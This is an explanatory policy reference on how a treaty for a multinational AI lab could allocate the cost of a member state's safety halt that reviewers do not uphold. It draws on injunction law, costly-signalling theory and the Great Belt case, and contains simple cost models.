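# Bonds and cost-bearing for member states that halt a shared AI lab

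## The right to halt a shared lab and who bears the loss

A shared frontier lab is an organization that several states fund together to build the most capable AI systems. Such labs exist only in proposals so far, and some of these proposals would let a single member state stop the lab's work. Here, a *halt* is a stop to training or deployment that one member, the *halting state*, orders on safety grounds and that a reviewing body examines afterwards. If the reviewers find the halt justified, they uphold it. If they do not, a payment clause in the lab's founding treaty would determine who bears the cost of the lost time.

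States would share a lab mainly to split its cost. Running a finished model costs more as more people use it, but training is a fixed cost that a small country pays in full. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) projected that the leading training run would cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028, and that the computing cluster behind it would cost $5.7 billion in 2026 and $20.6 billion in 2028. They estimated that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%. They proposed that mid-sized states pool computers, researchers and data, much as European countries did for the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus.

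High fixed costs also make a halt expensive. While a run is paused, the lab still pays for chips, buildings, power contracts and staff, which is the *idle-compute cost*. Members also lose out by getting results later, which is the *delay cost*.

### Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI"

The most concrete design to work from is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note with a plain-English draft treaty attached. Here, AGI (artificial general intelligence) means a system that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can. The design is modeled on Intelsat, the international satellite organization of the 1960s. According to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), the United States could have built the satellite system alone but gave up some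 control for the public-relations value of an international body.

The project would have nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries that the chip supply chain depends on (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Votes are proportional to equity. The United States holds 52%, the other eight founders hold 15% between them, 10% goes to all countries in good standing, and later investors can buy the remaining 23%. Most decisions need a simple majority. Major ones need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, although the draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the votes.

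On these numbers, the smaller members have some power to block major decisions but almost none to halt work already under way. Deploying a model is a major decision, so the United States needs about 15 percentage points of support from others to do it. But Forethought does not list stopping a training run among the major decisions, so a vote to stop one would presumably need only a simple majority, which the United States can supply or refuse by itself.

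Forethought's proposed project would spread its data centers across the founding members, with half of the capacity in the United States, and fit them with kill switches accessible to the leadership of every founding member. Forethought does not say whether one government could use the switches alone, but the natural reading is that it could. The proposal requires two-thirds of the founders to agree before anyone decrypts the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and it sets no such threshold for the switches.

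The stated purpose of the switches is to guard against American defection, for instance if the United States took full control of the data centers once AGI existed. But one government could use them just as effectively to halt a training run that it thought unsafe, or one that merely inconvenienced it.

The draft treaty covers contributions, profits, votes, the location of computers and the ownership of models, but it never mentions the switches. It does not establish who may use one, who reviews the decision or who pays for the stoppage. Members share profits in proportion to what they invested, so they would probably share the loss from a halt in the same way. The United States would then bear about half the cost of any halt, including one that another member ordered against it. Each of the other founders would bear, on average, just under 2% of the cost of a halt it ordered itself.

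### Why one member might hold the power, and how it might use it

Defection is one reason to let a single member halt the lab. Another is that states join more readily when the others cannot outvote them on something vital. In its survey of voting rules, Forethought reports that unanimity carries a low risk of exploitation and wins high compliance but makes decisions slow, and that security organizations use it more often than others do. A power to halt resembles a veto of this kind, but using it is more expensive because it interrupts work on which the lab is already spending money every day, instead of keeping the group from starting that work.

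*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) argues that the people working directly with a model will probably notice danger first, and that a loss of control could happen too quickly for a committee to respond. Its precedents include Toyota's production lines, where any worker who suspects a fault can pull a cord to stop the line, and airline training that teaches junior crew to speak up. The equivalent among states would be a member whose own experts or intelligence services notice something the majority has missed or would rather ignore. If that member calls a halt, it is a *sincere halt*, meaning that the member believes the work is dangerous, whether or not it is right.

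A member government might also halt a run to protect its own AI companies, win a concession in a budget dispute or let an outside ally catch up, while giving safety as the reason. This would be a *pretextual halt*. Hastings-Woodhouse raises the same worry about staff, who might sabotage progress while claiming a safety concern.

People both misuse public emergency stops and fail to use them when needed. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machinery, cites a British train operator that recorded 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018, with more than 4,100 minutes of delay. He also describes a Boston-area station where, in February 2026, riders walked past a man trapped in an escalator for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. The man later died. We can infer little from these cases about how often either failure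 would occur at a shared lab, because governments act in the open with partners they will meet again. But both failures are possible there, and a clause written only against false alarms could make members less likely to halt the lab when they should.

Outsiders may also be unable to tell which kind of halt they are looking at. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to Perez, the government cited a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known. It then trained a filter that blocked the bypass, and full access returned on July 1. A reviewer could see the need for a fix as support for the order and the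 thin public reasons as grounds for doubting it.

A reviewing body can also overturn a halt when the danger behind it was real. After the Deepwater Horizon oil-well blowout in 2010, the US Department of the Interior suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the order, calling it a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect. Perez notes that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and that two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Nobody doubted that deepwater wells could blow out, but the court objected to how widely the department had applied that fact. A body reviewing a halt at an AI lab could easily do the same, accepting that the danger was real but finding the halt too broad.

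### Pause powers in other proposals

Two further designs contain detailed pause powers, but neither deals with a jointly owned lab. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition to hold back AI far more capable than people. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations, a count of arithmetic steps. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either inspector could refuse. Once a run was under way, the coalition's technical body could order a pause if monitoring revealed worrying capabilities or behavior, and the pause would last until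 that body considered the run safe.

Either the United States or China can block a run alone before it starts. Once the run is underway, the technical body decides whether to pause it, but each member of the governing council can veto that body's decisions, so one state could apparently keep a run going against technical advice. The arrangement probably also reduces financial losses, because a lab whose run is blocked before it starts can schedule other work on the same chips.

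Under the draft, assessed contributions from council members fund the coalition's regular budget. Articles I to V, which contain the training rules and the governing bodies, do not require anyone to compensate a party for a paused run. Another version of the training rules, *Article IV* on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, gives an international agency the power to pause runs and also requires no one to pay compensation. Under that version, a party can appeal against excessive delay in the agency's review of a planned run. A successful appeal would presumably get the run approved sooner, but it would not return the money already lost.

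Hastings-Woodhouse writes about a project under the US government alone. Any member of the technical staff could trigger an initial halt through a designated contact, and the President could order one unilaterally. The staff member might have to justify the halt in writing within an hour, and a credible threat would go to the board and a senior official within several more hours. The board would decide whether to resume after the technical team presented a structured argument that resuming is safe, and she suggests that resuming might require a supermajority.

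She therefore relies on seniority to guard against sabotage. A junior engineer can stop the run briefly, but a pause of more than an hour needs a superior's approval. The pause rules include no charge for a mistaken halt. Relying on seniority works inside one government because the engineer has superiors. A sovereign member of a shared lab has none, which is one reason a drafter might use financial deterrents instead. The lab could still set a time limit, letting one member stop a run for a short period but requiring other members to agree to a longer pause. Intelsat's interim rules also had a time limit, although it made decisions easier to pass. In Forethought's account, important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, and after 60 days the extra requirement fell to 8.5%, which the United States could meet without European support.

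### The missing payment clause

Existing AI law gives little guidance on who should bear the loss when a lab is halted. Perez examined forty instruments, including statutes, international principles, technical standards and company policies, and found binding requirements to stop an AI system or service in only seven. He observes that several instruments demand a capacity to stop but don't specify the liability for a wrongful interruption. Where drafters have considered the harm from stopping, they have treated it as something to weigh beforehand. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, but that requirement would not have made anyone pay for the disruption.

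A brief search of preprints and the web found no published AI proposal that makes a halting state pay when its halt is not upheld, though the search was too small to show that none exists. For now, the idea rests on analogies with courts that require security before they freeze a defendant's business, rules by which states compensate one another, and fees that discourage weak claims. Each analogy fits a shared AI lab only in part, so a drafter who borrows from one should expect to adapt it.

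### An example lab and five possible rules

The *example lab* is an invented case for comparing the choices. It runs about one gigawatt of computing, and a halt costs $30 million a day, a round assumption that needs checking against real data-center costs. A 30-day halt would cost $900 million, not far below the $1.1 billion that Abecassis and colleagues projected for a leading training run in 2026. The lab's members include R, a rich state with a gross domestic product (GDP) of $20 trillion, and P, a poorer one with a GDP of $20 billion. P pays 0.1% of the lab's budget and would receive 1% of the benefit if a halt averted a disaster.

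Suppose P orders a 30-day halt and the reviewing body does not uphold it. The treaty could deal with the $900 million in at least five ways.

| Rule | When the halting state pays | What P pays in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Losses shared by all | Only through its ordinary budget share | $900,000 |
| Non-refundable fee | On ordering the halt, whatever the review finds | The fee, plus its share of the remaining loss |
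| Undertaking | After the review, if the halt is not upheld | Up to $900 million, with nothing put up in advance |
| Bond | In advance, by putting up money or a guarantee that the others can draw on if the halt is not upheld | Up to the size of the bond |
| Charge only for abuse | After the review, if the halt was careless, frivolous or in bad faith | Its budget share if the halt was honest and careful, otherwise up to $900 million |

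Forethought's draft would roughly default to sharing the loss. Sharing leaves P free to speak, but it also lets P impose $900 million of costs while paying a thousandth of that amount.

A non-refundable fee works like a court filing fee. It is the easiest of the five to administer, because nobody has to measure the loss or wait for a verdict before collecting the fee. Its weakness is that a member must pay even when its halt is justified. If P's halt exposes a real danger and the reviewers uphold it, P still loses the fee, although its warning helped everyone.

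An undertaking and a bond can cover the same debt. An *undertaking* is a binding promise to pay later, so its value to the other members depends on whether the halting state can and will pay if it loses the dispute. A *bond* removes most of that doubt because the money or guarantee is in place before the dispute begins. But the state must then raise the security just when it believes the lab is doing something dangerous, and if it can't do so in time, it can't order the halt, however good its evidence.

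Charging only for abuse has the clearest precedent among emergency stops. Perez quotes the notice on a 1933 London train alarm, which set a £5 penalty for improper use, and London's current railway byelaws impose a fine on anyone who activates an emergency system "without reasonable cause". A passenger who pulls the handle on reasonable grounds but is mistaken owes nothing. Abuse would be hard to prove at a shared lab, because a state acting on a pretext will normally have prepared a respectable safety case to support it.

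These rules can be combined. A treaty could require a bond and let the other members draw on it only in cases of abuse, or charge a small fee and share any remaining loss. An undertaking could cover every halt that fails on review or only the reckless ones. What triggers payment and how the money is secured are therefore separate decisions for a drafter, even though a single clause may contain both.

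Whichever rule the members choose, a bill set in dollars burdens them very unequally. The full $900 million is 4.5% of P's annual GDP and 0.0045% of R's, a thousandfold difference for the same mistaken halt. If all members shared the loss, P's ordinary budget share would be $900,000, or 0.0045% of its GDP, which would burden P about as much as the entire bill would burden R.

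## Deciding whether a charge would improve decisions to halt

A charge on failed halts could compensate the other members, and it could change which halts a member orders. Compensation only moves money between governments, and the chips sit idle either way, so the case for charging rests mainly on whether members would decide better if they faced a charge. Courts have long dealt with a similar problem, because they sometimes have to stop a business before they know whether it has done anything wrong.

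### How a court weighs two possible mistakes

A preliminary injunction is a court order, issued before trial, that requires one side of a lawsuit to do something or to stop doing it. The judge has to act quickly on incomplete evidence, and can err by stopping a defendant who later wins or by refusing to protect a plaintiff who later wins. In 1978 the legal scholar John Leubsdorf explained the test for these orders as an attempt to minimize the expected harm from such errors.

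Judge Richard Posner turned the idea into a formula. Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, reviewed an order that kept a distribution contract for surgical staplers alive until trial, after the manufacturer had declared it over. His rule was to grant such an order only if

*p* × (plaintiff's harm if the court refuses) > (1 − *p*) × (defendant's harm if the court grants)

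where *p* is the chance that the plaintiff will win at trial. Only irreparable harm counts, meaning harm that a later award of money would not put right. A plaintiff with a 40% chance of winning can still get the order if its harm is more than 1.5 times the defendant's. Harm to outsiders goes on whichever side of the comparison it belongs. In the stapler case, the distributor was holding somewhere between $10 million and $30 million of unsold stock from a manufacturer too close to insolvency to pay damages. The distributor had also posted a $5 million bond against the manufacturer's losses. Posner's court left the order in place.

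At a shared lab, the halting state is in the plaintiff's position and the other members are in the manufacturer's. The comparison of mistakes carries over easily, but the numbers are harder to get. Posner conceded that judges usually can't quantify these factors, and offered the formula as an aid to thinking, not as a new legal standard. *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure* went much further, calling such efforts "an abomination in theory and practice". That objection is stronger for AI than for staplers, since there is no track record for estimating how likely a training run is to end in disaster. But it matters less for setting a charge, because the right charge depends on each member's *share* of the benefit and the cost, which governments can at least negotiate.

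In *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate*, Bray (2026) argues that courts should give less weight to judges' early guesses about who will win, because those guesses are prone to error. Bray would have judges compare the irreparable harm from acting and from not acting, and pay more attention to what they can learn in the meantime. A court can grant an order for a day or a week and revise it as evidence arrives, and a shared lab could do the same with a halt. A one-day halt costs the example lab $30 million. If inspectors can settle the question in that day, the members save the additional $870 million that a month-long halt would cost.

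Bonds also change the court's comparison. Bray argues that if the plaintiff has put up enough security to repay the defendant's losses, those losses are no longer irreparable and no longer count in the comparison. A defendant can also post a "no-injunction bond", which covers the plaintiff's losses and may make an injunction unnecessary. It is hard to see how a lab's majority could offer the equivalent, because no government could credibly promise to compensate P for a catastrophe.

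### Letting the applicant decide and pay

When one government can halt a lab on its own judgment, nobody weighs both sides, as a judge would, before the work stops. The members can instead set a price on halting that makes the right decision in the government's own interest.

Brooks and Schwartz argued in *Legal Uncertainty, Economic Efficiency, and the Preliminary Injunction Doctrine* (2005) that injunctions already work roughly this way. A defendant who is unsure whether its conduct is legal gets the full benefit of that conduct, but discounts the harm to others by the chance that it will never have to pay for that harm. An injunction shifts the decision to the plaintiff, who must reimburse the defendant's compliance costs if the defendant ultimately wins.

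*Interlocutory Remedies* (Brooks 2016) gives the example of a seller who has promised goods that would cost her 70 to supply and that the buyer values at 100, so she ought to deliver. If there is only a 50% chance that a court will hold her to the contract, she refuses, because refusing saves her 70 and she expects to pay only 50 in damages. Suppose instead that the buyer can compel delivery at once, provided he repays her 70 if the court later sides with her. He receives goods worth 100 and expects to repay 35, which leaves him with 65, more than the 50 he would expect from suing for damages. If delivery cost 120, he would expect to repay 60 and keep 40, so he would do better to wait. Under this rule the buyer demands delivery only when the goods are worth at least what they cost to supply, whatever his chance of winning.

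This is probably the best argument for making a halting state pay the whole loss, but it depends on the buyer receiving the whole benefit. A member that stops a dangerous run shares the benefit with every other member, so if it must pay the entire cost of a mistake, it will weigh a small part of the gain against all of the loss.

### A model for the shared lab

The following model is this reference's own, and deliberately simple. Let *p* be the chance that a run is dangerous, *B* the harm that a halt would avoid in that case (after subtracting the cost of halting), and *C* the cost of a halt that turns out to be needless. Suppose for now that reviewers uphold a halt if the danger was real and reject it if the run was safe. The members as a group should halt when

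*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*

or, put another way, when the odds of danger, *p*/(1 − *p*), exceed *C*/*B*.

A single member faces different amounts. Let *b* be its own part of the benefit, *c* the part of the cost that it pays through the ordinary budget, and *L* the charge it owes if the reviewers reject its halt. Let *g* be any private gain it gets from delay when the run was safe, such as time for a domestic company to catch up. It halts when

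*pb* > (1 − *p*)(*c* + *L* − *g*)

so the odds it demands are (*c* + *L* − *g*)/*b*. The member and the group demand the same odds when

*L* = *C*(*b*/*B*) − *c* + *g*

For member P, which would receive 1% of the benefit, the first term is 1% of $900 million, or $9 million. Its budget share is $0.9 million. If it gains nothing from delay, the charge that aligns it with the group is $8.1 million, less than 1% of the loss.

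Suppose a justified halt would avoid $90 billion of harm, an arbitrary figure chosen for easy arithmetic. P's share is $900 million, and the group should halt at odds of 1 to 100.

| What P pays if the run was safe | Odds of danger at which P halts | As a probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its budget share, $0.9 million | 1 to 1,000 | About 0.1% |
| Its budget share and an $8.1 million charge | 1 to 100 | About 1% |
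| The full $900 million | 1 to 1 | 50% |

With no charge, P halts at odds ten times lower than it should, and if it pays the full bill, it waits for odds 100 times higher than it should. These ratios depend only on the shares, not on the $90 billion.

Both errors are harmful, but in this example one is much worse. If there were no charge, P would halt a run with a 0.5% chance of danger, leaving the members about $450 million worse off on average. If P faced the full bill, it would let a run with a 20% chance of danger continue, leaving the members about $17 billion worse off on average. If the potential disaster is large compared with the cost of a month's delay, a drafter should therefore worry more about setting the charge too high than too low.

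Two considerations might each justify a charge above $8.1 million, though neither justifies one close to the full cost. First, a member that pays almost nothing can halt the lab repeatedly, and each needless month costs another $900 million. Second, if any of nine governments can stop the lab, the most alarmed one decides, so honest mistakes will tend toward halting too often.

Changing some of the inputs could also reduce the charge to zero. Posner would count harm to outsiders, and an AI disaster would be unlikely to harm only the lab's members. If the whole world's benefit from a justified halt were ten times the members' benefit, and delay cost outsiders nothing, P's share of the total would fall from 1% to 0.1%. The charge that aligns P with the whole world's interest would then be zero. Reputation also reduces the charge needed. A government that wrongly stops a joint project will suffer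 some embarrassment at home and lose some trust abroad, and if P would pay $8.1 million to avoid that, it needs no further deterrent.

For a large funder, the formula can give a negative number. If R paid half the budget and would receive 40% of the benefit, its charge would be $360 million minus $450 million, or −$90 million. R already bears too much of the cost of its own halts, and charging it would make it even slower to halt. When a member's share of the benefit equals its share of the cost, those two terms cancel and the right charge is *g*, its private gain from delay.

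Courts have mostly ignored the equivalent of *g*. Lichtman (2006) argues in *Irreparable Benefits* that this is a mistake, using the example of a patent holder that gets a court order stopping a rival's research for several months. If the rival turns out to have done nothing wrong, it has lost months of work, and the patent holder has gained protection it was not entitled to. The loss and the gain may differ in size, and the prospect of the undeserved gain encourages weak lawsuits.

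At the lab, such gains could easily outweigh everything else in the formula. Suppose a month's delay would be worth $200 million to P because it helps a domestic firm. With no charge, P would halt even if it were certain that the run was safe. A charge of $208.1 million would correct for this. But if the same charge applied to a version of P with nothing to gain from delay, that P would not halt until it thought the chance of danger was about 19%, when it ought to halt at 1%. The right charge is therefore different for sincere and pretextual halts, and the treaty's drafters have to set it without knowing which kind will occur.

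### When reviewers get it wrong

So far the reviewers have always been right about the danger. Real reviewers won't be, and they may also reject a needed halt as too broad, as the court did after Deepwater Horizon. Let *e* be the chance that they reject a halt that was in fact needed. The member then halts when

*p*(*b* − *eL*) > (1 − *p*)(*c* + *L* − *g*)

and the aligned charge becomes

*L* = [*C*(*b*/*B*) − *c* + *g*] / (1 + *eC*/*B*)

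The correction is trivial when the charge is small and the disaster is large. With *e* at 30% and $90 billion at stake, P's charge falls only slightly below $8.1 million. Large charges are more harmful, because P would now wait for a 59% chance of danger, up from 50%, before risking the full bill.

The effect is much worse if the disaster is smaller. If a justified halt avoids $9 billion of harm, P's share of that benefit is $90 million. A 30% chance of owing $900 million has an expected cost of about $270 million, three times what P could gain. P would not halt the run even if it were *certain* that the run was dangerous. In general, a member never halts once the charge exceeds *b*/*e*, which is $300 million here. This is the most extreme form of a *chilling effect*, the loss of sincere halts because members fear the charge.

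Reviewers might also uphold a needless halt. If they do this half the time, a member that halts a safe run expects to pay only half the stated charge, and the treaty would have to double the charge to deter as much. Brooks mentions the same remedy in contract law, where parties can increase damages to allow for the chance that the wrongdoer escapes, but notes that courts are often unwilling to enforce awards above the actual loss. Doubling the lab's charge also doubles what a sincere member loses when the reviewers wrongly reject its halt. Better review, if the members can get it, deters abuse at a much lower cost than a bigger charge.

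### What a payment can reveal about motives

Treaty members can't just ask a government how much it would gain from delay, but they might learn something from what it is willing to risk. A *costly signal* is an act that shows sincerity because an insincere actor would not find it worthwhile. The economist Michael Spence developed the idea in 1973 using the example of education. Employers can't observe ability directly, but if able workers find schooling easier, a degree can identify them even if they learned nothing useful.

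*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) reports that Spence later distinguished this kind of signal from a "contingent contract", such as a warranty, in which the seller's return depends on quality that the buyer observes afterwards. In 1997, the political scientist James Fearon adapted both ideas to relations between states, as *sinking costs* and *tying hands*. A state sinks costs when it spends money it can't recover whatever happens next. It ties its hands when it arranges to suffer later if it backs down, for instance by making a public threat that voters would punish it for abandoning.

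Quek noticed that these two mechanisms differ both in when the sender pays and in whether the payment depends on what the sender does later. Varying these two features separately gives four mechanisms. The table matches each with the payment rules from the example lab.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Example between states | Payment rule for a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever happens | Building a nuclear base in an ally's country | Non-refundable fee |
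| Installment cost | Later, whatever happens | Maintaining the base | Ordinary budget share of the loss |
| Tied hands | Later, and only if it fails to follow through | A public threat | Undertaking, or a charge only for abuse |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it can offset the cost by following through | Bomb shelters, which make a later war less costly | Cash bond that the state gets back if the reviewers uphold the halt |

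A bond in the form of a bank guarantee combines a sunk cost with tied hands. The state pays the bank's fee whether or not the halt succeeds, but it loses the guaranteed sum only if the halt fails.

Quek tested the four mechanisms in December 2017 on 1,707 American adults recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. All of them read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war over territory. Quek randomly assigned each person one mechanism and a cost for X's threat of 0, 2 or 10, on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat if Z did not withdraw, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

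| Mechanism | Average credibility at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment cost | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible cost | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A low cost made the threat more credible only when X could get its money back by following through. For the other three mechanisms, credibility scores were slightly lower at cost 2 than at cost 0, but the differences could easily be due to chance. A high cost clearly raised credibility for sunk and reducible costs, and raised it more modestly for tied hands. For installment costs, credibility at the highest cost was not statistically significantly different from credibility at no cost.

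The numbers don't establish that a refundable deposit is the best signal. X paid nothing in the first column, yet the scores there range from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording of the four scenarios must have mattered a good deal. Scores for reducible costs rise most steeply partly because they start lowest. They are level with tied hands at cost 10 and slightly behind at cost 2. The participants were also judging whether X would do what it threatened, which X controls, whereas a halting state doesn't control whether the reviewers will agree with it. The safest lesson for a drafter is that a token fee probably won't persuade anyone of a member's sincerity.

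Observers may also miss a signal that does separate the types. In Quek's earlier games, players randomly assigned high resolve were more likely to sink costs, but their opponents were no more likely to back down after seeing them do so.

### Why a charge on failure works better than a flat fee

The theory answers this question more clearly than the experiments do. Suppose two governments are about to halt the example lab. One is acting on a pretext, would gain $200 million from the delay, and has a 90% chance of losing the review. The other is sincere, values its halt at $150 million, and has a 30% chance of losing.

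No flat fee can deter the pretextual halt and still allow the sincere one. The fee would have to exceed $200 million to deter the government acting on a pretext, but the sincere government would already decide not to halt at $150 million.

By contrast, a charge owed only on failure can deter the pretextual government without deterring the sincere one, because the pretextual government expects to pay 90% of it and the sincere government 30%. The pretextual government is deterred once its expected payment exceeds $200 million, so the charge must be above about $222 million. The sincere government still halts as long as its expected payment is below $150 million, so the charge must be below $500 million.

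This works only if the reviewers can tell the cases apart reasonably well. If the pretextual government hires good engineers and prepares a respectable safety case, its chance of losing might fall from 90% to 50%, and the charge would have to exceed $400 million. At 40%, the gap closes.

Yoder (2026) argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that a state's signal must burden dishonest senders but needn't burden honest ones. If it burdens both heavily, honest states tend not to send it, which makes it easier for dishonest states to pass for honest ones. Pure tied-hands signals are attractive because an honest state expects never to bear the burden. When reviewers are fallible, a charge on failure isn't quite a pure tied-hands signal, because the sincere government's expected loss in the example is still 30% of the charge.

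Yoder also argues that it is harder for states to reassure others that their goals are compatible than to convince them that they are willing to fight. A halting state has the harder task, because it must persuade the other members that it shares their goal of a safe and useful system while its halt hurts them. Yoder adds that states with incompatible goals have an incentive to misrepresent which issue is behind an uncooperative act. Citing safety for a halt made for industrial-policy reasons would be a clear example.

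### Applications to AI

Researchers applied the four mechanisms to AI policy before anyone applied them to halts. In 2023 CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, used them to classify a range of AI measures. It classed public promises to test models as tying a government's hands, licensing rules and testing facilities as sunk costs, and ongoing accounting of the chips in data centers as an installment cost. Its example of a reducible cost was investment in models that are easier to interpret, which costs money at first but may pay for itself later. These measures let governments and companies show good intentions in general, but none was a payment that depended on a reviewer's verdict.

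In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to threaten their survival. They argue that sunk and installment costs are weak signals, because an aggressive government gains even more from being trusted than a restrained one, so it would gladly bear the same costs and wait for its chance. A flat fee on halts has the same weakness, since the government that gains most from delay is the most willing to pay it. Patell and Guest see more promise in reducible costs such as escrow, where the United States would hand over assets and recover them only if it kept its word.

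But they doubt that any practical deposit would be large enough, because the gains from a decisive lead could be enormous and sums that look huge today might look trivial after AI-driven growth. The same could happen at a shared lab. If the delay were worth $2 billion to the pretextual government instead of $200 million, the charge would have to exceed $2.2 billion. That is more than twice the total cost of the halt, and it would stop the sincere government from calling a halt long before it deterred the pretextual one. So a charge may help deter halts called for ordinary commercial or budgetary advantage, but it offers little protection when a government thinks the balance of power is at stake.

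Patell and Guest also note that governments change, so a costly signal from one administration may reveal little about the next. This difficulty is less serious here because a charge on failed halts applies anew to each halt, and whichever government orders the halt faces it.

### How unequal wealth breaks the signal

All of these comparisons assume that losing a dollar hurts everyone equally, which is the assumption most likely to be wrong at a lab with members like R and P.

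Suppose the treaty charges a government $100 million if it halts the lab and then loses the review. A rich government acting on a pretext has a 90% chance of losing, so it expects to pay $90 million for a delay worth $200 million, and it halts the lab. A poor government with a sincere concern has only a 30% chance of losing, but each dollar matters ten times as much to it because the money would have to come out of hospitals or debt payments. Its expected loss is therefore equivalent to a $300 million loss for the rich government. It values the halt at the equivalent of only $150 million, so it doesn't halt the lab.

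The charge now has the opposite of its intended effect, and no other uniform charge would fix this. Deterring the rich, pretextual government still takes a charge above $222 million, but $50 million is enough to deter the poor, sincere one. With these chances and values, a single charge can deter the pretextual government without deterring the sincere one only if a dollar matters less than 2.25 times as much to the sincere government.

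It is debatable how much more a dollar matters to P than to R. P's economy is a thousandth the size of R's, but a small country can be rich per person, and its citizens may then feel a given loss per head no more than R's would. Posner made a similar argument in the stapler case, where he refused to attach legal significance to the difference in size between the two companies because a corporation's size doesn't show how wealthy its shareholders are. He allowed an exception where the smaller party might go bankrupt. The argument about shareholders is weaker for states, because income per head is public and a government has to pay from a budget that depends on the size of its economy, however rich its citizens are.

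Wealth can also matter before anyone weighs costs and benefits, if a party can't raise the security. Brooks describes a 1961 case in which Ralph Abernathy and other defendants lost libel suits brought by public officials in the segregated South. To stop the officials from collecting during the appeal, the defendants would have needed a $2 million bond against two awards of $500,000 each. They couldn't afford it, and a federal appeals court refused to help them. Brooks considers the original judgments obviously wrong in hindsight, so the bond requirement left the defendants unprotected even though they had a strong case.

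Even P's modest $8.1 million charge looks doubtful because a dollar matters more to a poor member. If a dollar matters ten times as much to P as to the group as a whole, and P's safety benefit stays the same, the most P should stand to lose from a needless halt falls from $9 million to $0.9 million. P already pays that much through its ordinary budget share, so it should face no further charge unless it would gain from delay.

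## Choosing what makes a halting state liable

A charge on failed halts needs a definition of failure, and drafters can choose from three basic rules. Under *no liability*, the halting state bears only its ordinary budget share of the loss, whatever the review finds. Under *fault-based liability*, it also pays a charge if the halt was careless, frivolous or in bad faith. Under *strict liability*, it pays the charge whenever the reviewers do not uphold the halt, however reasonable and honest it was.

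If the treaty doesn't say when a halting state is liable, a member that halts the lab will probably face almost no liability. In international law a state normally owes reparation only when it breaks an obligation, and a member that uses a power the treaty gives it hasn't broken one. The other members could claim that it had abused the power, but they would have no agreed test for abuse. They might also appeal to national law, since courts in many countries make a party pay for the losses caused by an injunction it turns out not to have deserved. Denmark tried this argument against Finland in 1991.

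### Denmark's demand in the Great Belt case

The closest precedent for charging a halting state is the International Court of Justice's *Passage through the Great Belt (Finland v. Denmark)* (1991). The Great Belt is a strait between Denmark's two main islands, and ships use it to enter and leave the Baltic Sea. Denmark was building a road and rail link across it, including a suspension bridge with 65 meters of clearance. The Finnish company Rauma-Repola made drill ships and oil rigs 80 to 150 meters tall and delivered most of them through the strait.

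Finland sued in May 1991, arguing that its right of free passage covered the rigs. A judgment was likely to take two or three years, so Finland asked for *provisional measures*, the Court's term for interim orders, to stop any work that would block the rigs in the meantime. Denmark asked the Court to refuse. If the Court did order a stop, Denmark wanted Finland to undertake to repay "any and all losses" if Finland lost the case, which amounts to strict liability backed by an undertaking.

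*Written Observations by the Government of the Kingdom of Denmark* put the cost of a three-year stop at $453 million. This included $126 million in extra project costs, $156 million in extra interest and $171 million in lost toll earnings. The total left out harm to the wider Danish economy, which the document described as substantial but did not price. The example lab would lose $453 million in about fifteen days.

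Per Magid, one of Denmark's representatives, argued before the International Court of Justice that liability for an unjustified injunction was a general principle of law, which the Court may apply alongside treaties and custom. He had asked lawyers in the countries that Denmark could reach quickly. The table gives the law as he described it on July 2, 1991, according to the Court's transcript.

| Legal system | When the party that obtained the order pays |
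|---|---|
| Denmark, Norway, Sweden | Whenever its main claim fails, regardless of fault |
| Germany | When the order proves "unjustified from its inception", regardless of fault |
| France | When the court dismisses the main claim; in 1971 the highest court upheld an award to a landowner whose neighbor had stopped his building work |
| England | When it loses, under an undertaking that the court can't compel but can demand as the price of the order |
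| United States (federal courts) | When it loses, out of security given beforehand; good faith is no defense |
| Italy | For urgent orders, when it acted "without normal diligence"; for orders stopping construction, the court can also require security |
| Finland | When it "needlessly" sought the measure |

In Magid's view, the risk of paying makes a claimant more restrained, gives the other side some comfort and encourages both to settle. Finland's co-agent, Martti Koskenniemi, had compared Denmark to a man whose building work blocks the road to his neighbor's property, and had said that almost any national court would stop the work. Four days later, according to the International Court of Justice's transcript of July 5, Magid replied that Finland could not rely on national law for the injunction without also accepting the liability that comes with it.

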